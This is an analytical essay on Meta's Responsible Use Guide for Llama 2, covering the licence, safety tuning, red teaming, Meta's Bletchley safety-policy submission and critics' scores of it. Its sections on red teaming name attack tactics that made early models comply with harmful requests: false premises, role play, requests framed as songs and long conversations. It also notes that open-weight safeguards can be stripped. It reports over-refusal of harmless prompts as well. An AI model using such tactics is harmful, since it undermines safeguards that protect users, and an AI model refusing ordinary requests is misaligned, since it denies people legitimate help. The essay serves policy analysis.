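# Meta's Responsible Use Guide for Llama 2 (July 2023)

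## Why Llama 2 was released with a guide for developers

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* is a 22-page booklet of advice for software developers. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published it in July 2023 together with Llama 2, a family of large language models. These are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then write, summarise and hold a conversation. Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2 and build products on it, and wrote the guide for the people who would. The first edition's subtitle describes it as "resources and best practices" for the "responsible development of downstream large language model (LLM)-powered products".

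The guide divides responsibility for safety between Meta and developers. Meta trains and tests the general model and publishes what it found. Once developers decide what their product is for, they "are responsible for assessing risks associated with that use case" and for making the product safe. Meta says it splits the work this way because some precautions taken early in training can make the finished model worse, and some risks only become clear once the product's users and purpose are known. A chatbot for bank customers, for example, can go wrong in different ways from a homework helper for children. The guide therefore covers four stages of development, from choosing a use to giving users a way to report bad answers.

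Llama 2 is a foundation model, usually defined as a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. *PRISM* (2024), a design framework for the safety of open models, takes this definition from a 2021 paper by Bommasani and colleagues. The people who adapt the model are called downstream developers. Meta published Llama 2 in two forms. The pretrained model has only learned to predict text. Llama 2-Chat is the same model after fine-tuning, a further round of training on much less data, which Meta used to make it converse and refuse dangerous requests.

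Both forms came with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it. Meta called this "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes Llama models as open-weight instead, partly because their licences restrict what people may do with them.

A company that keeps its weights private, as OpenAI does with GPT-4, runs the model on servers it controls, so it can monitor requests, cut off a customer, or replace a faulty model for everyone overnight. A company that publishes its weights loses this control. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists two of these losses among the distinctive properties of open models: the developer cannot revoke copies that people already have, and it cannot monitor or moderate use on other people's machines. The developer also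 cannot force an update. In the guide, Meta tells developers that it is "critical" to keep track of new versions and use the latest one, but it can do little more than advise them. Users can also remove the refusals that Meta trained into the chat model, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), they can remove the safeguards of open-weight models relatively easily.

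Once developers have downloaded Llama 2, they are often the only ones who can filter what users type, notice misuse or fix a fault. Meta could still influence them through a contract and advice, and it wrote both.

### From Llama 1 to Llama 2

Meta had released the first Llama model under tighter limits than Llama 2. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), dated 24 February, offered the model under a noncommercial licence and promised to grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Meta said the limits were meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". About a week later, on 3 March, somebody uploaded the model to the forum 4chan as a torrent, a file that users pass directly to one another, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported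 five days later that anyone could now download and alter the model, and that Meta did not intend to give up open research.

In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They said that the leak had been predictable and that Meta appeared to have done no "meaningful risk assessment" before the release. They granted that openness lets outside researchers find flaws and keeps a few firms from dominating the field, but argued that, at this stage, a company can update and police a centralised model more effectively than an open one. They also found Meta's documentation less thorough than OpenAI's, and asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through its own servers.

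The senators wrote to Meta that ChatGPT had refused to write a note from a fake son asking for money, while Llama wrote it. The comparison is weak evidence about open release itself, because ChatGPT was a finished product with safety tuning and the first Llama was a foundation model. It does show what developers get when they download a model without that tuning. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* cited experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, and Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

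Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta (2023) released Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use. The letter is very unlikely to have prompted the release, because Meta had been training the model since January, before it announced the original Llama. The letter may have influenced the documentation, since the senators had complained that it was sparse and Llama 2 came with extensive documentation, but this is a guess.

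Microsoft was Meta's "preferred partner" for the launch, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the partnership at Microsoft's Inspire conference. Microsoft put Llama 2 in the model catalogue of Azure, its cloud service, where developers could combine it with Microsoft's content filters, and the two companies made it run on Windows PCs. Amazon's cloud service and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, offered it too. Microsoft already used OpenAI's systems in Azure and in its search engine Bing, and Engadget's *Meta and Microsoft release Llama 2, an AI language model* presented the deal as a way to give Microsoft's business customers more choice. For safety, the partnership mattered mainly because it gave developers on Azure easy access to filters, which those who ran the weights on their own computers had to find or build themselves.

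### Four documents, one of them binding

Meta published Llama 2 with a research paper, a model card, a licence and the guide. In the paper, *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe how they trained the models and report their test results. The model card condenses this to about a page for people deciding whether the model suits them. It lists the model sizes, training data and intended uses, and puts use in languages other than English out of scope. The guide adds advice on turning the model into a product.

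Unlike these three, Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* is binding. It grants a royalty-free right to use, copy and modify the models, on conditions. Firms whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a separate licence. No one may use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. Users must also follow the Acceptable Use Policy, which is part of the contract.

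Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* has four groups of forbidden conduct:

- breaking the law or violating other people's rights, which covers terrorism, child exploitation, harassment, discrimination in jobs or housing, malware, and practising medicine or law without a licence;
- activities that risk death or injury, such as military uses, weapons, illegal drugs and the running of critical infrastructure;
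- deliberate deception, including fraud, disinformation, spam, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human work;
- failing to tell end users about known dangers of the system.

Most of the usage rules in Llama 2's licence concern what people do with the model, and very few concern how carefully they build with it. The main exception is the duty to disclose known dangers, which overlaps with the guide's suggestion that developers "consider" informing users of risks and limitations. The ban on presenting output as human-made also has a counterpart in the guide. The rest of the guide, including all its advice on testing and filtering, has no matching duty in the licence, which never mentions the guide. A developer could ignore the whole guide and remain in good standing, so long as the product avoided the forbidden uses and its users knew of any known dangers. Meta nonetheless cited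 the guide in October 2023, when the UK government asked for its AI safety policies.

The licence places the risk on users, which gives legal force to the guide's division of labour. Meta supplies the models "as is", disclaims liability, and has users agree that they "assume any risks associated with" their use. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so to learn of a breach it depends on tips sent to an email address that it prints in both the policy and the guide.

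### What Meta did before release

Meta did some of the safety work itself, mostly on the chat model. Touvron and colleagues began with a few thousand examples in which annotators wrote a hostile prompt and then a safe, useful answer. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, an annotator writes a prompt, compares two answers from the model and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and the chat model is trained further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Meta collected more than 1.4 million such comparisons. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims sometimes conflict.

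The last technique was context distillation. The researchers put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt, then trained the model to give the resulting, more careful answer without that sentence. Because the method could also make good answers vague, they kept only the answers that the safety reward model scored higher than the original.

Meta also had more than 350 people attack the models over several months, which is known as red teaming. They included employees, contractors and outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. The team measured how many prompts per person per hour produced a forbidden answer. For the smallest model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45, or from about one success every half-hour to one every two and a quarter hours. That is real progress, but a practised attacker could still expect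 to succeed within an afternoon. The red teamers also tested whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and the researchers called those findings "marginal". Meta held back a fourth size of model, with 34 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), because of a "lack of time to sufficiently red team" it.

Raters judged each model's answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts. Llama 2-Chat broke the safety rules about as often as ChatGPT and the open chat models tested, or less often. Meta wrote the rules, and Touvron and colleagues concede that this probably favoured their models.

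By contrast, the pretrained model's training data was not filtered for toxic text, though the researchers removed some sites full of personal information. They chose to keep the toxic text because a model trained on hate speech is better at detecting it, crude filters can remove what minority groups write, and a model trained on unfiltered text seemed to need fewer examples to become safe later. Automatic tests show the effect on the sizes Meta released, in billions of parameters.

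| Size | Toxic output, pretrained | Toxic output, chat | Truthful and informative, pretrained | Truthful and informative, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21.25% | 0.00% | 33.29% | 57.04% |
| 13 | 26.10% | 0.00% | 41.86% | 62.18% |
| 70 | 24.60% | 0.01% | 50.18% | 64.14% |

The chat model's near-zero scores come from a benchmark, and the researchers warn that such tests may miss prompts written to make a chatbot fail. The gap between the columns is still very large, and anyone could download either version. Touvron and colleagues therefore say developers should deploy the pretrained model "only after significant safety tuning". They also tell developers to run their own safety tests on the chat model before deploying it, because Meta had tested only in English and could not have covered every use.

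### Meta's case for openness

In the letter that opens the guide, Meta first argues that pretraining a large model is too expensive for small organisations, and that carbon emissions would add up if everybody trained their own. If Meta pays once and shares the result, small businesses can compete on a "more level playing field". Meta is right about the expense and the emissions. According to the research paper, training Llama 2 took 3.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips and caused an estimated 539 tonnes of carbon emissions, which Meta says it offset.

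Meta also argues that openness makes models safer. It writes that more people will study an open model and that "collaboration will make these models better and safer". Without that collaboration, safety work would be limited to what a few large companies attempt on their own. In the launch announcement, Meta said developers and researchers can stress-test the models, "identifying and solving problems fast, as a community".

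Openness plausibly helps people identify problems, as even the two senators accepted, but solving them is harder. When someone finds a flaw in Llama 2, Meta can publish a better version, but the flawed copies keep running until their owners choose to replace them, and people who like the flaw never will. Meta's licence also limits collaboration by barring anyone from using Llama 2 to improve a rival model. Analysts who spoke to Robison (2023) for *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* saw commercial strategy in the terms. One of them, Andrew Cornwall of the research firm Forrester, thought Meta wanted to become the default provider and make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price. That motive gave Meta a reason to release the model whether or not the safety argument held, though it does not make the argument wrong.

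The argument from cost is also hard to reconcile with the division of labour between Meta and developers. Meta's letter is about small firms that cannot afford to train a model, and such firms are unlikely to have 350 red teamers or a million human comparisons either. A small firm gets some of the benefit of Meta's red teaming and comparison data if it starts from the chat model, but has only the guide if it starts from the pretrained model.

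## What the guide asks developers to do

The guide covers a product's development from the choice of a use to the first complaints from users. Suppose a bank whose programmers have never trained a language model wants to use Llama 2 to answer customers' questions about cards, fees and disputed payments. Customer support is the first use the guide lists, so the bank is close to the kind of developer Meta had in mind.

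### Determining the use case

Meta gives this stage a single page. It assumes that most readers already know what they want to build, and suggests that the rest consider uses that "improve the lives of people and society". It then recommends an internal risk assessment of how the product could affect its users and other people. Developers can interview or survey likely users, or study similar products. For readers new to the subject, the guide links to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to a resource centre run by NIST, the US standards agency.

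The bank's assessment should find risks that no test of the general model would reveal. The assistant might misquote a fee, tell a fraud victim that the money is gone when the bank could recover it, or start giving investment advice. It could also harm people who never use it, for example by telling a customer what a former partner spent from their joint account.

A bank's assistant that can only explain published terms can do far less damage than one that can look up accounts and freeze cards. The guide barely discusses the choice between the two. It also gives no method for ranking risks and no example of a use that is too risky to build.

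### Fine-tuning for the product

Meta divides fine-tuning into four steps: writing a content policy, preparing data, training the model and evaluating it.

The content policy sets out what the product's model may and may not produce. Meta says it should reflect the laws of the sector and region and the needs of particular users, such as children. Annotators will later use the policy to label training examples, and filters will enforce it, so vague rules cause problems at both stages. If the bank bans "financial advice" without defining it, annotators will disagree about whether the assistant may tell a customer how to avoid an overdraft fee. Financial advice also needs care because, in tests by Touvron and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat had relatively more safety violations in the unqualified advice category, which includes finance, although the rate was still low.

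Meta recommends using clean data that represents the people and subjects the product will deal with, and splitting it into training, validation and test sets. The bank would probably use old customer chats, which leave out everyone who prefers to telephone and contain many names and account numbers. Meta suggests checking the data for gender, racial, linguistic and cultural bias, but warns that deleting everything problematic can backfire. People who label examples also bring their own opinions, and Meta warns that badly written instructions can make this worse.

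During training, the software shows the model an example, measures the error in its prediction and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Meta names four techniques for making the model safer at this step:

- In supervised fine-tuning, people write prompts together with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. Touvron and colleagues collected 27,540 such examples for Llama 2-Chat, having found that fewer, better examples beat millions from outside datasets.
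- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Meta also used on Llama 2-Chat, people's rankings of answers steer the training. Meta notes that these can come from a product's users as well as from trained annotators.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the fine-tuned model does some of the ranking. It receives a prompt, a pair of answers and the relevant guidelines, and predicts which answer follows them better. This is cheaper than paying people, but a model that has misunderstood a rule will repeat the mistake in its rankings.
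- In safety context distillation, also used on Llama 2-Chat, the model trains on the careful answers it gives when told to be safe.

The guide briefly describes context distillation but omits the check against vague answers that Meta's researchers used on Llama 2-Chat. A bank that read only the guide could build an assistant that lectures customers who ask about a fee.

Meta also does not explain which technique suits which developer, or what each one costs. The bank would most likely start from the chat model and use supervised fine-tuning, because learning from human feedback requires a second model and many comparisons between responses. But supervised fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, a risk Meta does not mention. *DataShield* (2026) found that fine-tuning on the same set of ordinary instructions barely affected Llama 3's safety but severely weakened Qwen2.5's.

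The last step is evaluation. Developers can use automatic benchmarks, human raters or another language model as a judge, and they should test on examples the model did not see in training. They then gather more data and repeat the process until they are "satisfied with the model's performance".

Meta also recommends regular red teaming by people from varied professions and backgrounds who resemble the product's likely users. It says subject experts should judge and label the model's answers. In practice, regular testing means automating part of the work, because human labelling is expensive.

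The bank could recruit fraud investigators, call-centre staff and customers who write poor English. They would find better ideas for attacking the model in the research paper than in the guide. Touvron and colleagues had their testers try false premises, misspellings and role play, and found that early versions often complied with harmful requests when a tester asked for a song or used positive language. Across the models they compared, long conversations produced unsafe answers more often than single questions did. A customer who disputes a payment may write ten messages, so testing only single questions would make the assistant look safer than it is.

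The bank also needs to test harmless questions that sound alarming, because its customers will ask things like how to kill a direct debit. Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but it refused far more often on 210 harmless prompts that Meta's researchers wrote to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet.

The guide also gives advice on privacy. An attacker may try to work out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference) or to reconstruct typical examples of that data (model inversion). The guide also mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker words an input to get round the model's restrictions. It says companies that fine-tune on personal data "should consider testing" whether the model has memorised any of it. For example, a bank could type the start of a real customer's message and see whether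 the model completes it with the account number. Removing account numbers before training would be safer still.

### Addressing input- and output-level risks

Meta expects even a well-tuned model to fail sometimes, so the third stage adds safeguards around it. A filter on the input can block a message or trigger a fixed reply. If a customer reports a stolen card, the bank may prefer to show the emergency number every time instead of a reply from the model. Meta warns that such restrictions can make a product worse to use, and tells developers to weigh this against the gain in safety. Developers can also use prompt engineering, which means adding instructions or background to the customer's message before the model receives it. The bank might add the current table of fees and an instruction to answer only from that table. Meta advises testing the whole system after any such change, since a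 new instruction can cause new problems.

The simplest output filter is a blocklist of phrases that the model may never use. This works for slurs, which offend in nearly any context, but Meta points out that a word with a sexual meaning may also have a medical one. Similarly, a bank that blocked the word "scam" would also block replies that could help fraud victims. Classifiers, which are models trained to categorize replies by meaning, work better but are harder to build.

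Classifiers also make mistakes. The following figures, all invented, illustrate the decision the bank would face. Suppose the assistant drafts 100,000 replies a day and 1% of them break the content policy. The classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the replies that comply. The table compares this with a stricter setting, which catches 95% but wrongly blocks 5%, and with the original classifier on a better-tuned model that breaks the policy only 0.1% of the time.

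| Daily result | Bad replies drafted | Caught | Missed | Good replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 1,980 |
| Stricter classifier | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 4,950 |
| Original classifier, better-tuned model | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1,998 |

More than two-thirds of the replies the original classifier blocks are good. The stricter setting stops 50 more bad replies but also blocks 2,970 more good ones, or about 59 for each additional bad reply stopped. The bank should probably use the stricter setting if the missed replies reveal other people's account details, but not if they are merely curt. Better fine-tuning cuts the misses to ten a day but doesn't reduce the number of good replies blocked, because almost all replies were good to begin with.

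The bank must also decide what a customer sees in place of a blocked reply. If it hands every such conversation to an employee, the original classifier creates 2,880 handovers a day. At five minutes each, they take 240 hours of work, or 30 people on eight-hour shifts. Meta suggests measuring safeguards with public sets of test prompts and standard metrics, but sets no limit on how many bad replies a product may let through or how many good ones it may block.

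Meta tells developers that their filters should cover every language used in the region where the product is available. It calls careful checks of safeguards in languages other than English "critical" because Llama 2 was trained mostly on English. Touvron and colleagues report that English made up 89.7% of the training data, German 0.17% and Spanish 0.13%. Most of the rest was text whose language their software could not identify, including computer code.

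A bank in London that followed the advice literally would have to filter content in dozens of languages. The advice also fits poorly with the model card, which lists use in any language other than English as out of scope. The bank's safest option would be to detect when customers use another language and transfer them to a person.

### Building transparency and reporting for users

The guide asks developers to give users an easy way to give feedback once the product is running. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is enough, but a free-text box can reveal problems that nobody foresaw. Developers should also track how often users report replies, read those reports along with selected samples of the model's output, and use what they learn in further training.

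Customers are more likely to report rude answers than wrong ones, because a customer who asks about a fee cannot tell that the answer is out of date. Reading random samples will not help much either. In the example with the original classifier, about 97,000 replies a day reach customers and 100 of them break the policy, so an employee who read 1,000 at random would find about one. The bank would do better to sample replies that the classifier almost blocked, or conversations about money the customer has lost.

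Meta also recommends telling users about the system's risks and limitations before or during use, and says developers should not claim or imply that an AI is human. Developers may also publish a system card, which explains how the product works. Meta suggests giving users some control, for example by letting them choose between several answers or edit the text. These options suit a writing tool, but they would not work for a bank telling customers what its fees are.

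### Why Meta advises against heavy filtering

Nearly all of this work comes after pretraining. Meta's reason is that if developers filter the training data too heavily, the model "may not recognize and handle unsafe content appropriately". Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's training data for the same reason.

Meta had evidence for this from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, published two months before Meta's guide. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models on differently selected text. The models with the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. They also did worse on unrelated questions, though this may be because they had less text to learn from.

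In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of 4chan posts, up to a quarter of the data. Models trained on more 4chan data produced more toxic text but were also better at detecting toxicity. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to steer them away from toxic language, those trained on some 4chan data produced less toxic text than those trained on none. This supports Meta's reasoning, but the models were small and the smallest share of 4chan data added was 5%. Touvron and colleagues' classifier rated only about 0.2% of Llama 2's English documents as probably toxic.

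Filtering training data seems to affect dangerous knowledge differently from toxic language. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts related to biological threats before training and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, far more than models with safeguards added afterwards. The researchers suspect that a model can pick up toxicity from almost anywhere, while precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a filter can remove. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt.

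Hacking skills look harder to filter out of a model than biology knowledge. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from an open-weight model's training data. The released model still solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. One likely explanation is that a model that programs well can work out much of what was removed.

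Developers can also act early without deleting data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety-focused data entered pretraining. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, models generally resisted attacks better if the safety data had been introduced at the start or a fifth of the way through pretraining. Meta filtered more in 2024. For Llama 3, it removed websites likely to contain unsafe content, sites ranked as harmful under its own safety standards, and known adult sites, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

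Meta's reason for waiting until after pretraining to address harms holds up fairly well for toxic language but poorly for knowledge of biological weapons. This difference matters for how work is divided between Meta and developers, because only the company that pretrains a model can choose its pretraining data. A bank that builds an assistant on Llama 2 can filter what the assistant says about pathogens, but it cannot change what the model was pretrained on.

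### How firm the advice is, and what it leaves out

Meta writes that developers "are responsible for assessing risks" and for applying best practices to make their products safe. It also calls it "critical" that they examine every layer of the product and respond to the risks they find. These statements are firm but very general, and the wording is usually softer for particular actions. Developers "should consider" learning from human feedback, testing for memorised personal data, and telling users about risks, and they "can" apply blocklists and classifiers. Some specific advice is firmer, such as never to pass an AI off as human. The guide rarely uses "must", though it does so when explaining that filters need well-formatted inputs.

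Meta lets each company choose among the guide's recommendations, based on its own legal and risk processes and the law where it operates. A company could therefore read the guide, adopt none of the specific measures, and truthfully say that it had considered them.

Some of this flexibility is reasonable, because a bank, a game studio and a hospital should not all have to meet the same error rate, and Meta could not have known in 2023 what every product would need. But Meta could have asked each developer to set a limit and write it down before launch, without knowing anything about the product. The guide sets no pass mark for any test, so a team facing a deadline can interpret "satisfied" however it likes. In *Responsible Use*, New America complained that Meta was trusting developers a great deal and that even well-meaning ones might struggle.

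Meta also does not suggest how many people a developer needs, how long red teaming should last, or who should have the authority to stop a launch. It does not ask developers to keep test results or a log of incidents. It comes closest by suggesting a system card, which describes the product but need not record how it failed. If the bank's assistant misquoted fees for a month, an investigator might find no record of what the bank had tested or who had approved the assistant.

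The guide asks developers to report faults in the model, risky output, security bugs and breaches of the licence, and lists a separate contact for each, but developers have no duty to report anything to Meta. A bank that discovered a new way to make Llama 2 produce dangerous answers could fix its own product without telling anyone, leaving the flaw in every other developer's product.

Finally, the guide covers attacks on a product, such as jailbreaks, but gives no advice on stopping people from using the product to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Meta knew about the weapons risk, because it bans weapons development in the Acceptable Use Policy and had red-teamed Llama 2 for it. The omission matters most for a well-meaning firm that builds a general assistant or a programming tool. Users can ask such a product for almost anything, and nothing in the guide would prompt the firm to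 check whether they can get working malware. It matters less for the bank, which can block everything unrelated to banking, and a person who wants to build a weapon would ignore the guide anyway.

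## The Bletchley submission and how it was judged

In September 2023, two months after Llama 2 came out, the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Her government was due to host the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The companies published their policies on 27 October. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* named six of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A seventh company, Inflection, joined late.

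On the same day, the government published its list of 42 practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), grouped under the nine areas it had asked the companies to cover. It called the list a "potential menu" for the few companies at the cutting edge and said it was not mandating any combination. It defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Meta responded under all nine headings, mostly by describing its work on Llama 2 and on its consumer chatbots, although it could have argued that much of the list did not apply to it because Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4.

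| Area | Practices on the government's list | Main content of Meta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | Past experience, White House commitments |
| Evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Research paper, red teaming, the guide |
| Reporting and information sharing | 3 | White House commitments, the guide, licence, paper, model card |
| Security, including model weights | 8 | Secure computing, White House commitments |
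| Reporting of vulnerabilities | 3 | Feedback tools, contact addresses, White House commitments |
| Identifying AI-generated material | 3 | Labels and watermarks in Meta's own products |
| Research on risks | 4 | Research programmes and partnerships |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | 6 | "See response above." |
| Data controls and audits | 4 | Privacy reviews, excluded websites |

### What Meta said about the guide

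Meta (2023) named the guide in two of the nine answers and the White House commitments in four, introducing the commitments with almost the same sentences each time. Meta and six other companies had made these eight voluntary commitments to the US government in July. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the July text covered only models more powerful overall than any released by then, and gave GPT-4 as an example of a model they had to surpass. The commitments Meta cited most often therefore did not cover Llama 2, the model it discussed most.

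In its answer on evaluation, Meta says the guide offers further guidance on fine-tuning, "including detailed safety alignment efforts and evaluation results". The guide contains no evaluation results. On its sixth page, Meta uses the same words to describe the research paper, so whoever drafted the submission probably copied the phrase and attached it to the wrong document. Readers could still find the results, because the same answer cites the paper, but the mistake made the guide look like evidence about Llama 2, when it is mainly advice to other companies.

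In its answer on reporting, Meta says the guide has "extensive information about the safety mitigations we've put in place". That overstates what the guide contains. One page covers how Meta built Llama 2, and a single sentence there lists the safety work on the chat model. Later pages explain some of the same techniques as options for developers, but not how well they had worked for Meta. Meta made a more modest claim in *Building generative AI responsibly*, a report it also cites in the submission, where it said it had provided the guide "to share best practices".

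Meta also recommended the guide to "policy professionals", although its stated purpose is to support developers. It was a reasonable choice for an official without technical training, since most of it is far easier to read than the research paper. But an official who read only the guide would have learned what a careful developer might do and almost nothing about how Llama 2 performed in tests.

Meta's summary of the advice itself is accurate, apart from one hopeful phrase about "the developers who will follow these instructions", which were optional.

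The guide was thus a supporting document. The licence supplied the binding rules, and the research paper supplied most of the substance on evaluation, including the categories of risk, the kinds of attack and the red teaming. Meta added that more than 2,500 hackers had tested models from several companies, including its own, at the DEF CON convention in August. That was the month after Llama 2's release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

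The guide added evidence that Meta had told developers how to make their products safer. The government wanted companies to share information with downstream users to help them reduce risks. It also wanted companies to "require" the organisations that deploy their models to run evaluations for their own context. Meta recommends such evaluations in the guide, but its licence does not require them.

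### The answer on misuse

Under the heading about monitoring misuse after release, Meta wrote only "See response above," referring to its response on reporting vulnerabilities. That response describes buttons for reporting bad answers from Meta's own chatbots and lists the same four contacts for Llama 2 that the guide prints near its end. All of these depend on somebody choosing to report a problem. A fraudster who runs Llama 2 at home will not do that, and the victims are unlikely to know which model wrote the message that fooled them.

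Meta could have given a better answer by drawing on the guide. The government's six practices on misuse include filtering inputs and outputs, training and prompting models to avoid harmful replies, and restricting users who repeatedly set off the filters. The guide suggests a version of each to developers. Meta could have written that it expected developers to do this work because it could not do it for them. Officials would then have had an obvious reason to ask how Meta would know whether developers had done it.

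### The Leverhulme scores

Within days, 15 academics and specialists compared the six companies' policies with the government's list. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published the results in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, through Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The scorers gave each company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score.

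Meta came last with 48%. Amazon scored 58%, OpenAI 74%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, and Anthropic 82%. Meta did well on research into risks but lost most of its points on security, including the security of model weights, and on preventing and monitoring misuse.

The scorers graded documents, an unavoidable limitation in a review done this quickly, so a company that took precautions but did not write them down would lose points. Meta's three words on misuse could hardly have earned much, whatever the company did in practice. Amazon's answers were also short, and it came second to last. Anthropic lost points on data because it seemed to have misread the question.

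Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledged that Meta's low marks touched on the "emotive debate" over open models. They quoted the UK Government, which had written that many of its methods for preventing the misuse of higher-risk models "are unavailable" to companies releasing open models. The government added that such companies can still try to enforce their licences, but have far fewer ways to respond to misuse than a company that runs the model itself. The UK's AI Security Institute has since made a similar point in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

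### Whether the list was biased against open models

Meta's defenders could reply that the government wrote criteria for closed models and then invited an open developer to be assessed against them. This objection has some merit. The government says its section on misuse "focuses on models deployed via API services", meaning models that customers use over the internet while the company keeps the weights. Elsewhere it calls open-sourcing an irreversible form of deployment and advises companies to try small or reversible releases first.

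The organisations it thanks for their help also include some with known doubts about openness, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and none that mainly develops open models. In the centre's report *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that a developer should not open-source a highly capable model, at least initially, if its risks are extreme enough to outweigh the benefits.

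The government sent the list to the companies, including Meta, before publishing it. It wrote that open models have "significant benefits" for researchers, including safety researchers, and that these benefits may sometimes outweigh the risks. It also noted that independent evaluators have more opportunities to test open models.

Any bias probably explains only part of Meta's result. Meta scored 48%, or about 40 of the 84 points. Open release makes four of the six practices on misuse harder to follow: monitoring use, filtering, restricting individual users and withdrawing a faulty model. Full marks on all four would have given Meta at most eight more points and brought it to 57%, just behind Amazon. Even that estimate is generous, because none of the six companies met the practice on withdrawing models. More lenient marks on a few other practices could have moved Meta past Amazon, but it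 needed about 22 more points to catch OpenAI.

Openness is also a poor excuse for low marks on security. The eight security practices include screening staff, planning for incidents and keeping track of valuable data. A company can do these whether or not it later publishes a model, and until it decides to publish, it has the same reason as any other company to guard the weights. In the submission, Meta promised to restrict access to unreleased frontier weights and to run a programme to detect insider threats.

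Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence of these measures up to the end of 2024 and gave Meta 0% on weight security, although it scored at least 60% on the commitments overall. Ten of the other 15 companies also got 0% on weight security. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so Meta's weights may have been secure, but more than a year after Meta made the promise, outsiders could not confirm that it had been kept.

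### Soares and Gray

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, also ranked Meta's policy the worst of the six. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, he called it "far worse than Amazon's". Soares had only skimmed the policies, but Matthew Gray, whose comments appear in the same essay, read them more closely and agreed about Meta. Gray summarized the company as one that "believes in open source" and was "fighting the brief at several points".

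The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be, because Soares and Gray had compared notes and both knew the Leverhulme scores. Gray had also persuaded Soares to change his view of Google DeepMind. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a later blog essay, accepted the Leverhulme ranking except for OpenAI's place in it, and interpreted Meta's answers as a polite refusal to act responsibly. Gray doubted how much anyone could learn from such documents. He thought a company's record was a better guide, because its answers offer little to evaluate unless it resists the questions or writes something foolish.

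Soares objects to publishing weights at all. He expects AI to become so capable, perhaps within a year and perhaps in decades, that releasing the weights "effectively guarantees human extinction". He also thinks publication already does more harm than good, because it adds to the number of groups building advanced AI, which makes a race between them harder to slow. In his view, it also leaves a public trail that helps others reconstruct a dangerous discovery, and it gets researchers into the habit of sharing results without thinking about the long-term consequences.

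His prediction about extinction concerns future systems, so a person could accept it and still think Llama 2 was safe to release. His case against Llama 2 rests on its effects on competition and research habits. These effects are plausible, but he doesn't estimate their size or weigh them against what safety researchers gain from open models. If he is right, though, improving the guide would achieve very little, because the people who worry him most would not follow it and those who did would still be helping to spread the technology.

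These reviewers all judged Meta's whole submission, not the guide itself, so a low mark for Meta on weight security doesn't show whether the guide offers a bank good advice on filtering.

### New America's review of the guide

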